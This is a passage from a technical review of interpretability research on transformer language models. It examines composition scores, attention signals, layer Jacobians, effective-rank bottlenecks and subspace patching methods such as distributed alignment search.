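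This is why Merullo and colleagues attribute part of the model's difficulty with long lists to crowding. When they moved the three components into the region for the correct object, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists. The gains were smaller for longer lists, as expected if the regions had become too small to use.

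However, Merullo and colleagues used the position of the correct answer to choose where to move the components. The experiment therefore shows that the mover head can follow a correct index, but it doesn't rule out that the original errors came from the inhibition heads computing the wrong one. They also left out one inhibition head, because it had the weakest effect and three dimensions are easier to plot, so three isn't a measurement of the channel's dimension. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as lists grew, although more slowly, and it is unknown whether they use the same mechanism.

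### The signals behind one attention decision

Merullo and colleagues started from known circuits and selected components by hand. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) automated the selection by combining the weights with the activations for a given text. They split W_QK into its singular-value paths, which turns the attention score between two positions into a sum of 64 terms for a GPT-2 head:

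score(i, j) = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

The vectors u_k and v_k are the query and key directions of the k-th path, and σ_k is its gain. The k-th term is large only if the first stream has a large component along u_k and the second has one along v_k.

Franco and Crovella treat as noise the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. Suppose the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.2. The last four add up to −0.2, so they count as noise, and 6 and 3 are the signal. In GPT-2 small, on 256 prompts like the one about Mary and John, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer and often only two or three.

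The low count is weaker evidence for a narrow channel than it seems, because the rule cancels small positive terms against negative ones. If the 64 terms were drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, and their total was one standard deviation above its average, the rule would still select only about four or five of them. Removing the selected signals and observing the effect gives better evidence.

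*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) defines signals by their effect on attention. For a head that attends from one token to another, the method looks for a small subspace and a small set of earlier components such that the attention would not have occurred if those components had written nothing to that subspace. One obstacle is that attention depends on how each score compares with the others, so adding 10 to a single score can redirect nearly all the attention, even though adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

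In their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella replace the attention weight with "relative attention", the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others. If four tokens have scores of 5, 1, 0 and 2, the last three average 1, so the relative attention of the first is 5 − 1 = 4. Relative attention is positive whenever a token receives more than an equal share of the attention. Because it is linear in the scores, it also splits exactly into contributions from each singular-value path and each earlier component.

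The method consistently found small subspaces. Removing the signals changed the model's performance on the tasks, even though the residual streams before and after removal had very high cosine similarity. The method also found the signals behind attention sinks. In GPT-2, those signals were at the token receiving the attention, and in Gemma-2 2B, they were at the token attending to it.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2025 method included many components that were unnecessary for the attention. The revised method treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the actual attention weight, then removes candidates, starting with the most important, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for every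 head that matters produces a circuit for a single prompt, with components as nodes and signals as edges. The table gives the average circuit sizes for the name-completion task.

| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, 2026 method | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

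Most of the signals used only one singular direction. Removing selected signals often affected task performance, even though the cosine similarity between the residual streams before and after removal was close to 0.99. Where the model attends can therefore depend on a very small part of the stream. The search stops once the attention weight is low enough, so it finds signals that are necessary for the attention but not all those that contribute to it. The 33-fold drop in edges for Gemma-2 2B shows how much the size of a circuit depends on the method.

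Many of the signals had a recognisable meaning. A language model proposed a short description of each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a second step tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The signals changed with the prompt. In GPT-2, both the circuit and the signals its heads received depended on the order of the names. Across prompts in four languages, many of the same components took part, but the signals were often specific to one language. A head may therefore use a single direction on each prompt but many directions across prompts. Wu and Pillow gave a similar warning about brain areas under different conditions.

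Many newer models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so no single W_QK applies to all distances between tokens. This had prevented Merullo and colleagues from computing query and key scores in those models. Franco and colleagues also solved this problem, by applying the rotation to the streams first, which leaves one fixed matrix per head. Wang's definition of W_QK omits the rotation, so the query and key scores for the Pythia models in Wang's survey are probably approximate.

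### A census of every pair

Studies of known circuits can't show whether strong channels are common, so Wang computed the composition score for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs and the largest Pythia about 130 billion, nearly all of them pairs of neurons. Wang rearranged the products so that most of the computation involves only 64 × 64 matrices for GPT-2's heads, which reduced the running time to 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for the largest model on one consumer graphics card.

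An earlier ranking, in *Measuring affinity between attention-head weight subspaces via the projection kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), covered only the heads of GPT-2 small. According to Wang, it reported the top 20 pairs and ignored singular values, so a direction that a head hardly uses counted as much as its strongest one.

Wang compared each head pair with a baseline in which one of its matrices kept its singular values but had a random orientation. Averaged over queries, keys and values, between 70% and 89% of the head pairs in each model were more than two standard deviations from this baseline. Some pairs, which Wang calls super-coupled, were more aligned than chance would produce, and others, which Wang calls avoidant, were closer to perpendicular.

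| Model | Type of composition | Super-coupled | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Key | 55% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small | Query | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-2 small | Value | 25% | 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Key | 84% | 4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Query | 50% | 10% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Value | 31% | 50% |

In an avoidant pair, the earlier head writes mostly along directions that are private with respect to the later head. Avoidance was more common than coupling for value composition in all seven models, and Wang leaves the reason open.

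Training produces both super-coupling and avoidance. In models with random initial weights, 2–3% of pairs were more than two standard deviations above the baseline and a similar share were more than two below it, about as expected by chance. After 1,000 training steps, 61–84% of the query and key pairs in two Pythia models were super-coupled and none were avoidant. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing until the end of training.

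These percentages reflect how reliably a pair differs from chance more than how strong the link is. Random rotations of a 64-dimensional subspace in 768 dimensions barely change the score, so a tiny excess over chance can be many standard deviations. For two heads with equal gains, the super-coupling threshold under Wang's formula is a C of 0.0368, compared with a chance level of 0.0361. Real heads have unequal gains, which raises the threshold, but a super-coupled pair may still have only a weak connection.

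For this reason, Wang used a stricter test to decide which links to draw on a map of GPT-2 small. The test compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same type that are the same number of layers apart. Of the 28,512 possible links between heads, 1,051 (3.7%) passed. Many of the strongest channels skip several layers. The median selected link spanned five layers, compared with four for all possible links.

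A few pairs of neurons also line up much more closely than chance would explain. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs, or about three in every million, had a C above 0.5, whereas random directions would almost certainly produce none. On ordinary text, the activations of these paired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so at least some of these channels seem to be in use.

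### Removing a community of heads

To test whether the map reflects how the model works, Wang used an algorithm that groups heads with many links among them. GPT-2's heads fell into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. In the map, the top key writer for every induction head was the previous-token head from Merullo and colleagues' test. No single component of that head had stood out in the test, so a link can apparently be strong without being concentrated in a single component.

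Wang then disabled the whole community and measured how well GPT-2 could still copy. Each of the 32 prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The model can predict the tokens only in the second block, by copying them from the first, so the drop in its average loss from the first block to the second measures induction. Wang disabled each head by replacing the information it moved with the average for ordinary text, which removes anything specific to the prompt.

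| Heads disabled | Share of induction lost |
|---|---|
| Community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
| Five known induction heads | 60.8% |
| Random sets of 30 heads from the same layers (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

Wang obtained similar results in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, the community could include more than half the heads in a layer, so its boundary was less informative.

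The comparison with random sets is a weaker test than it looks, because most random sets would leave the main induction heads intact. The difference between 94.7% and 60.8% is more useful, because it suggests that the other 25 heads in the community contribute to copying, even though disabling any one of them has little effect. Wang found this group using only the weights, so the map identifies components that work together. But disabling a head removes everything it writes, so the experiment can't show which directions carry the information or how many of them copying needs.

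### Possible channels and the whole stream

Even a very high composition score doesn't mean that information passes through a channel. A head might write along exactly the direction that a later neuron reads, but attend to the first token on nearly every text and add almost nothing to the stream. Some strong scores between neurons could also reflect interference weights, which are by-products of superposition. A low score doesn't rule out a channel either, because there may be a narrow one that only splitting the heads would reveal.

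A model has a bottleneck at a given depth only if the channels that cross that depth share the same few directions. Channels that are each narrow can still use many directions between them, just as four layers that each read a different coordinate together use all four.

The census offers some evidence against heads sharing a subspace in this way. If all the heads wrote to and read from the same ten-dimensional subspace, the average C² for randomly oriented pairs within it would be 1/10, far above the chance level of 1/768, and avoidant pairs would be rare. But in GPT-2 small, 27% to 65% of head pairs are avoidant, depending on the type of composition.

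Wang also pooled the matrices of all the heads with the embedding and output matrices, and ranked the directions of the stream by how strongly these matrices read from or write to them. The strengths declined smoothly, with no clear cutoff between a small set of heavily used directions and the rest. Two of the top ten are the directions whose removal eliminated most of GPT-2's ability to copy repeated text.

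## How small changes at the input narrow to a few directions

A composition score compares two components at a time and does not depend on the text. For a particular text, a layer's Jacobian describes how a small change in the stream entering the layer affects the stream leaving it, through all the layer's components and the skip connection together. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small change near the input alters the stream at the end. Fernando and Guitchounts did this for three language models and found that a few directions dominate the result, which they call a "cumulative low-rank bottleneck". Whether this is a bottleneck depends on what happens to the weaker directions and on how well the matrices describe a model processing real text.

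### Layer Jacobians and their product

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and a layer adds the square of the second to the first:

next state = (x₁ + x₂², x₂)

If x₂ is 1, raising it by 0.01 raises the first coordinate of the next state by about 0.02 and the second by 0.01. The Jacobian J collects these rates of change, with one row for each output coordinate and one column for each input coordinate. When x₂ is 1, its rows are (1, 2) and (0, 1). When x₂ is 0, the 2 becomes 0, so the same layer has different Jacobians for different inputs. The ones on the diagonal come from the skip connection. In general, J = I + R, where R is the Jacobian of the layer's update.

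By the chain rule, a small change before the first layer of a 32-layer model reaches the final state through the product of all the layers' Jacobians:

P = J₃₁ ⋯ J₁ J₀

Small distortions compound when the layers' Jacobians are multiplied together. Suppose each layer stretches the same direction of a 4,096-dimensional stream by 15.5% and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. The effective rank of one layer's Jacobian is almost exactly 4,096. After 32 layers, the gain is about 100 along the stretched direction and 1 along all the others, and the effective rank of the product is about 20.

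The stretched directions don't have to line up from layer to layer. Suppose each layer acts on a plane by stretching one direction by a factor of 1.5, shrinking the perpendicular direction by the same factor, and then rotating everything by a random angle. Some layers partly undo the previous layer's effect, but the effects don't fully cancel. After 32 layers, the combined map typically stretches one direction by a factor of about 26 and shrinks the perpendicular direction by the same factor.

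This helps explain how Jacobians can compound even when neighbouring layers seem unrelated. Fernando and Guitchounts compared each layer's 64 most amplified output directions with the next layer's 64 most amplified input directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.016, the value expected by chance.

### Effective rank in three trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts took 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and recorded the stream at each passage's last token. They then computed each layer's Jacobian at the recorded activation by automatic differentiation, which is also used to compute gradients in training. They repeated the analysis on OLMo 3 7B with its random weights from before training.

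| Model | Layers | Width | Effective rank, last layer only | Effective rank, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 436 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 2,560 | – | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 32 | 4,096 | 4,006 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 32 | 4,096 | – | 42 |

The effective rank fell most steeply in the early layers. Some of these layers distort the stream much more than those in the example above. In the first five layers of Llama, the largest gain was about a million times the smallest, while in the middle layers the ratio was between about 100 and 1,000.

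To save computation, the researchers kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama and for OLMo's 32-layer products, so these effective ranks cannot exceed 512. Llama's 436 for a single layer is close to that limit, and the real value could be in the thousands, as it was for OLMo's untrained last layer, where they kept every singular value. OLMo's 326 for the untrained 32-layer product could also be far too low. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained value of 42 as two orders of magnitude below initialisation, but this is true only in comparison with the untrained single layer's 4,006, and 42 is about an eighth of the value for the untrained 32-layer product.

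Dropping the small singular values can also make a product look more concentrated than it is. In the example with one gain of 100 and 4,095 gains of 1, keeping only the top 512 reduces the effective rank from 20 to 1.6. This doesn't seem to have happened in Gemma, because the full calculation gave 5.9 and one limited to 512 values gave 5.92. For OLMo, two calculations with this limit multiplied the layers in opposite orders and gave 42 and 55.5. Without the limit the order wouldn't matter, so the OLMo figure is only approximate. The difference between the trained and untrained models is much larger than this discrepancy and is good evidence that training concentrates the response to small changes.

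### Non-normal matrices

A layer can concentrate changes even when its Jacobian has the same eigenvalues as the identity matrix, which leaves every change as it is. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The Jacobian with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) leaves the direction (1, 0) unchanged, and both of its eigenvalues are 1. But its gains are 2.41 and 0.41, because it turns a change of (0, 1) into (2, 1).

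Such a matrix is non-normal. A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and its gains are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The only normal matrix whose two eigenvalues are both 1 is the identity, which has an effective rank of 2, compared with 1.14 for the non-normal matrix here. If there are 32 identical layers and x₂ stays at 1, the product of their matrices has rows (1, 64) and (0, 1). Its eigenvalues are still both 1, but its effective rank is almost exactly 1.

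Reading from one direction and writing to another therefore produces non-normality, and transformer layers do this constantly. Fernando and Guitchounts measured it by comparing the 64 directions a layer's Jacobian responded to most with the 64 it wrote to most. In Llama, the overlap rose from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29, out of a maximum of 1. Without the skip connection, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. Late layers look almost symmetric because their updates are small compared with the input that the skip connection copies forward, but the updates themselves still read from and write to different directions.

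The paper describes the early layers as nearly pure rotations, but rotation alone can't cause a bottleneck, because a pure rotation is a normal matrix that passes every direction on at full strength. Complex eigenvalues indicate that a matrix rotates some plane of the stream, and about 98% of the eigenvalues in all three models were complex. A share this high is also typical of random matrices. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers, only about 51 eigenvalues are real on average, so nearly 99% are complex.

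To find out how much non-normality contributes to the low effective rank, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition, which rotates the coordinates until the matrix is triangular, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part above it. In the two-coordinate example, the non-normal part is the single entry 2. They multiplied the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian by a factor between 0 and 2, without changing the eigenvalues, and recomputed the product.

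| Model | Effective rank, non-normal part removed | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The same changes barely affected the untrained OLMo model. The paper concludes that removing the non-normal part "largely dissolves the bottleneck", which fits OLMo better than it fits Llama or Gemma. OLMo's effective rank returned almost to its untrained value, but Llama's rose only to 45, or about 1% of the width. In Llama and Gemma, most of the concentration remains even when every layer's Jacobian is normal.

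One control experiment replaced the non-normal part of the matrices with random numbers of the same total size, which raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The learned structure is evidently more concentrated than random noise. But the comparison is less clean than intended, because the random numbers were placed above, on and below the diagonal, which also changes the eigenvalues.

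The other control kept every layer's gains and eigenvalues but rotated each layer at random relative to the others. Llama's effective rank rose only to 16.5, whereas OLMo's rose from 55.5 to 305. Each OLMo layer was still as lopsided as before, so the trained model's low value must depend on how its layers line up. This is hard to reconcile with Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that neighbouring layers are at most weakly coordinated. Their overlap measure covers only 64 directions in adjacent layers, so it would miss coordination among weaker directions or over longer distances. Even by that measure, OLMo's updates showed some coordination after training. Without the skip connection, the overlap averaged 3.8 times the chance level and peaked in layers 6 to 14.

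### Weak directions are not lost directions

Fernando and Guitchounts claim that the low effective rank limits how many independent features can reach the output. Superposition weakens this claim, and the claim fails for a single input even without superposition.

The product with one gain of 100 and 4,095 gains of 1 has an effective rank of 20, but it doesn't shrink changes in any direction. A change along any of the 4,095 directions with gain 1 is the same size at the output as at the input, and inverting the matrix recovers all 4,096 values. In the two-coordinate example, the effective rank is almost 1 after 32 layers, but both input changes can still be recovered exactly. The second coordinate passes through unchanged, and subtracting 64 times any small change in it from the change in the first coordinate gives the original change in the first.

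Effective rank describes how the response to a random small change is distributed. In the example with 4,096 directions, on average 71% of the squared size of the response lies along one direction and the rest is spread over the others. To first order, the ordinary rank limits what can pass at one input. In practice, a direction is useless if its gain is so small that rounding errors hide it or no later component can respond to it. Counting the gains large enough to avoid both problems would test the claim more directly.

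The trained models' gains span many orders of magnitude, so some directions probably become negligible, unlike in the example. But we can't tell from an effective rank of 7 whether the eighth direction has a tenth of the largest gain or a billionth.

There is also evidence that Llama 3.1 8B needs far more than seven directions. In Wang and colleagues' test at a middle layer, restoring 99% of the model's predictive ability took 96.9% of the stream's dimensions. That result concerns the variation between real texts, where replacing one word with another replaces the whole embedding. A Jacobian describes only changes small enough for the layers to respond almost linearly.

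The product also stops just before the model's final normalisation, which rescales the state to a standard length and so removes any small change along the state's own direction. If a dominant direction lies mostly along the state, much of its large gain has no effect on the predicted probabilities. Including the final normalisation and the output matrix would give a count closer to the number of directions the predictions depend on.

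### A text with only one token

The researchers computed the Jacobians exactly, but in an artificial setting. They passed each recorded activation through an isolated copy of the layer as if it were the only token in the text. With only one token to attend to, an attention head gives it a weight of 1 regardless of W_QK, so the head's output is just W_OV times the normalised stream.

On the original passage, the same head might give the current token only 5% of its attention. The single-token setting would then make the head's direct response to that token twenty times too large. It also omits what the head would have collected from other positions and any change in where the head attends. Because attention's output is different, the input to the next MLP is too, and the researchers take the MLP's derivatives at a state the model may never have reached on that passage.

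The missing paths include those needed for copying. In the "Harry Potter" example, an induction head at the second "Harry" uses information stored at the first "Potter". A small change in the stream at "Potter" would affect the prediction several tokens later, but a single-token Jacobian contains no path between the two positions. At best, the effective ranks of 6 or 7 describe how a change travels up one position's stream, and they don't measure how many directions across all the earlier positions the final prediction can depend on.

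Using only last tokens narrows the sample further. Many passages of encyclopaedia text end with a full stop or a line break, so 1,000 passages might have only a few different final tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that other inputs could give different results but expect the overall pattern to hold.

### The average of many Jacobians

The effective ranks probably also come from averaged Jacobians, and a mean matrix can behave differently from every Jacobian that went into it. The test of non-normality used the mean of each layer's 1,000 Jacobians and gave an effective rank of 7.1 for the unmodified Llama. This is close enough to the main result of 6.7 to suggest that both used the mean matrices.

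Suppose one text makes a layer pass on only x₁ and another makes it pass on only x₂. Each Jacobian has rank one, but their average passes on both coordinates at half strength and has rank two. If the layer passed on a different direction for each of 1,000 texts, the average would have rank 1,000. A model could therefore have a one-dimensional bottleneck on every text even though its average Jacobian has high rank.

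Averaging Jacobians across texts can also create a bottleneck that is absent from each text's own Jacobian. Suppose one text's Jacobian preserves both coordinates, x₁ and x₂, while another's preserves x₁ but reverses the sign of x₂. Both Jacobians have rank two, but the effects on x₂ cancel in their average, leaving only x₁.

Multiplying the averages of successive layers introduces another error. Suppose two layers both pass on x₁ for half the texts and both block it for the other half. The pair's average gain is 0.5, but each layer's average is also 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives only 0.25. Multiplying each text's own Jacobians and then comparing the results would avoid all three problems.

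Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, construct an extreme case in which the mean is misleading. Their matrices all have the same rapidly declining gains, assigned to a fixed set of directions in an order chosen at random for each matrix. A few directions dominate each matrix, but over many matrices every direction receives the same average gain, so the mean has no dominant directions.

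They also derive what makes a direction survive averaging. The mean Jacobian's gain along an input direction is the average size of the response multiplied by its coherence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the responses align across texts. This leaves aside an additional average over later token positions. For example, if a unit change produces a response of (3, 0) on one text and (0, 4) on another, the average size is 3.5. The average response is (1.5, 2), with length 2.5, so the coherence is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. If the second response were (−3, 0) instead, the coherence would be zero.

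A mean Jacobian therefore favours directions that have the same effect everywhere. The J-lens, a readout of activations built from an averaged Jacobian, relies on this property. But directions that matter a lot on particular texts can disappear from the mean.

To test whether this happens in real models, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four language models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They used 96 prompts from 16 sources, including Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, the mean Jacobian's 100 largest gains formed a visibly different pattern from those of the individual Jacobians, and its leading directions also differed.

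These Jacobians ran from the middle of the model at one token to the last layer at the next token, so they measured the paths between positions that the single-token setting leaves out. The skip connection links each position only to itself. It adds the same identity matrix to every same-position Jacobian, and averaging leaves that matrix unchanged, so the difference between the mean and the individual matrices might be smaller in Fernando and Guitchounts's data.

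### Whether different texts share the same directions

If the layers amplified the same directions on every text, averaging would do little harm. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tested part of this in Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer and compared every pair. Their score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well the strongest output directions of two Jacobians line up, with more weight on directions with larger gains.

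For arbitrary inputs, the agreement scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but were lower in the middle ones. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the scores varied less across layers and were around 0.5 in the middle. The mean Jacobian therefore probably summarizes the early and late layers better than the middle ones, where the response depends more on what the text is about.

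The score compares only output directions, which is an important limitation. Suppose a layer reads x₁ and writes to x₃ on one text, but reads x₂ and writes to x₃ on another. The output directions match perfectly even though the input directions differ. All texts could therefore share a few output directions while the model remained sensitive to thousands of different input directions. Skifstad and colleagues also compared single layers, and moderate differences between layers could compound in a product, just as gains do.

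Their steering experiments offer some indirect evidence that one set of Jacobians can work for many texts. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to change what a model writes. The researchers computed Jacobians around one average sequence of activations and used them to choose the vectors for every prompt, adjusting the strength to the current activation. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.16% to 0.18%. A controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reduced it to 0.80%.

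So the averaged linear description was accurate enough to help, at least for changes along one chosen direction. It could have failed to predict the response in most of the stream's 2,304 dimensions and still worked for this purpose.

### Exact linear maps for single inputs

Another way to avoid averages is to analyse one input at a time. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for whole models, with attention between positions included. The method runs the model on a prompt and then treats certain quantities as fixed numbers: the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, and the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation. With these frozen, everything else in the model is linear. The final vector y is then a sum of one matrix per token, each multiplied by that token's embedding:

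y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

Golden calls the matrices J⁺ "detached" Jacobians. The Swish function shows how they differ from ordinary ones. Swish multiplies its input by a factor s(x) that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The detached version freezes the factor, giving the linear map 0.88x, which reproduces the output exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.09 because it includes the change in the factor. It predicts the effect of a small change in x, but multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

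Golden applied the method to six families of models, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. At standard 32-bit precision, the maps reproduced the final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the singular values fell very quickly, and many of the strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words, such as "most", or to related words, such as "bridge" and "highway".

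To track the number of directions through the layers, Golden used stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to each layer declined steadily with depth, to about 1 to 3 according to Fernando and Guitchounts. The stable rank of the individual layers' maps had a large peak near the end of the model. As with the Jacobian products, the low number of directions comes from the layers combined, not from each layer separately.

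Fernando and Guitchounts regard the agreement between the two methods as strong evidence that the narrowing is real. The agreement addresses two weaknesses of their analysis, since Golden's maps include attention and involve no averaging. However, stable rank is even more sensitive than effective rank to one large value. It is 1.4 for the product with one gain of 100 and 4,095 gains of 1.

Exactly reproducing the output for a single prompt can't show how many directions the model needs, because for any input vector and any output vector there is a rank-one matrix that turns the first into the second. The low stable rank also depends on what Golden chose to freeze. For example, freezing the attention weights removes any effect an embedding has on where the heads attend. Golden also notes that the map changes drastically a short distance from the input it was computed for. The map describes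 how the model assembled one output from its input, whereas an ordinary Jacobian describes which small changes to the input would have altered that output.

### Sensitivity compared with the spread of activations

A Jacobian's rank and the number of dimensions that activations occupy can vary independently. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) show that the difference can matter for what a model can do. They measured both in 26 trained vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector. They then tested whether each encoder represented how the parts of an image were arranged. Given a picture of simple shapes, the encoder had to pick out another picture with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. The wrong choices had the same shapes in other positions.

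Three measures of how the vectors spread out over ordinary photographs, including the participation ratio, barely correlated with accuracy (0.02 to 0.11). The effective rank of the Jacobian from the image to the vector correlated with accuracy at 0.69. Chung and Kim compute this rank as a participation ratio of unsquared singular values, estimated from a limited number of random directions, so their values of 14 to 30 can't be compared with the language-model results.

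The correlation doesn't show that a higher rank causes better performance. Only five of the 26 encoders scored above the 25% expected by guessing, and the three best, with 34% to 45%, were all ResNet-50 models, an older design without attention. Part of the correlation could reflect the type of network. But the correlation was also 0.69 in a separate test of 13 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. That test used natural photographs and descriptions with altered objects or attributes.

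Training lowered the Jacobian's effective rank in all 26 encoders, from an average of about 31 to 18 with random noise as the input. OLMo's effective rank also fell with training. Among the trained vision encoders, those that kept more of their sensitivity did better on the arrangement test, so the narrowing may hurt performance on some tasks.

In DINOv2, the effective rank dropped briefly to 4 in the middle of the network and then partly recovered. These values appear to describe the whole path from the image to each layer. If they do, the middle layers must still have been passing on more than four directions, because later layers can amplify a weak direction but can't restore one whose gain has fallen to zero.

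## Testing whether a subspace carries the information

A Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes to the stream. To find out whether a model uses a subspace, researchers make much larger changes within that subspace while the model processes a text. Deletion removes the part of the stream inside the subspace and tests whether the model needs it. Patching replaces that part with its value from another text and tests whether this alone changes what the model does.

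### Deletion and patching

Let V be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The part of a stream x inside the subspace is VVᵀx, so deletion replaces x with

x − VVᵀx

Patching uses two texts, A and B. The model processes B, but the part of the stream inside the subspace comes from the run on A:

x_B + VVᵀ(x_A − x_B)

Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and a later head prints "Mary" if the first is positive and "John" if it is negative. Text A produces (2, 5, 1) and text B produces (−2, 4, 3). Deleting the first coordinate when the model runs on B leaves (0, 4, 3), which gives the head no signal. Patching in the first coordinate from A instead gives (2, 4, 3), and the head prints "Mary", although the rest of the stream still comes from B.

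Both tests can miss a subspace that contains the signal if the stream holds a second copy elsewhere. When the head adds the two copies together, deleting one doesn't change the head's choice, and patching one gives 2 − 2 = 0, which doesn't determine a choice. Deletion can also make an uninformative subspace look important. If a coordinate is close to 50 on every text and later layers depend on this constant, setting it to zero ruins the model's predictions, although the coordinate carries no information about the text. Patching has no effect here, because A and B have the same value, and replacing the coordinate with its average would also do no harm.

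A result means little without controls. Repeating the intervention on random subspaces of the same size shows how much effect to expect from size alone. This is an easy standard to beat, since two random directions in a 768-dimensional stream contain on average only 0.26% of its squared length. Patching the complement, meaning every direction perpendicular to the subspace, shows whether the same information is also available elsewhere. The loss on ordinary text shows whether deleting the subspace removed one ability or damaged the whole model. Testing on new inputs shows whether the subspace carries a general signal or one specific to the texts used to find it.

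### Learning which direction to patch

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns the subspace to patch. The researcher names a property the model might represent and collects pairs of texts that differ in it. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace until patching it makes the model behave as if the property had changed. The search uses only the model's predictions and assumes nothing about how the model works inside.

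Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied DAS to the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John, looking for a subspace that carries the order of the names. They trained the patch to increase the model's preference for the correct name when two prompts had the names in the same order, and to reduce it when the order differed. They tested the result on new names, objects, places and sentence templates because they had found that DAS can overfit when the training prompts contain only a few names.

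Patching one direction in the residual stream at the last token, between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7% and switched the answer in 74.8% of cases. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Replacing the entire stream at that point reduced the preference by 123.6% and switched 54.8% of answers. A direction trained to have a large effect can evidently exceed the effect of a complete swap, so the size of the effect alone doesn't show how accurately the direction matches what the model uses.

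Makelov and colleagues therefore compared the DAS direction with one they computed without DAS, the direction in the residual stream that would most strongly shift the mover heads' attention between the two names. The cosine similarity between them was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, so DAS had found something close to what the mover heads read.

One dimension was enough partly because the prompts differed only in the order of two names. One direction can represent a choice between two options, such as "Mary" and "John". More varied prompts might need more directions, as longer lists did in Merullo and colleagues' experiments.

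### Pooling what all the heads read and write

Wang looked for an important subspace in the weights instead of training one. Each attention head contributes four matrices, for its queries, keys, values and output. For one of these matrices, X, and a unit direction v, the squared composition score is

C² = ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖²

This is the share of the matrix's total squared gain that lies along v. Adding the scores for all the matrices gives vᵀSv, where S is the pooled matrix:

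S = Σ_X XXᵀ / ‖X‖²

The sum includes the embedding and output matrices but leaves out the MLP neurons. Dividing by ‖X‖² makes every matrix count equally, however large its weights are. The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues are the perpendicular directions that the model's heads use most overall. Wang calls this method reader-writer PCA.

For example, suppose one matrix reads only x₁, another has 80% of its squared gain on x₁ and 20% on x₂, and a third reads only x₃. The totals for the three coordinates are 1.8, 0.2 and 1, so x₁ is the leading direction. In GPT-2 small, S pools 576 head matrices and three others, so its 768 eigenvalues add up to 579. Because the eigenvalues decline smoothly, with no clear cutoff, Wang kept the top ten as candidates.

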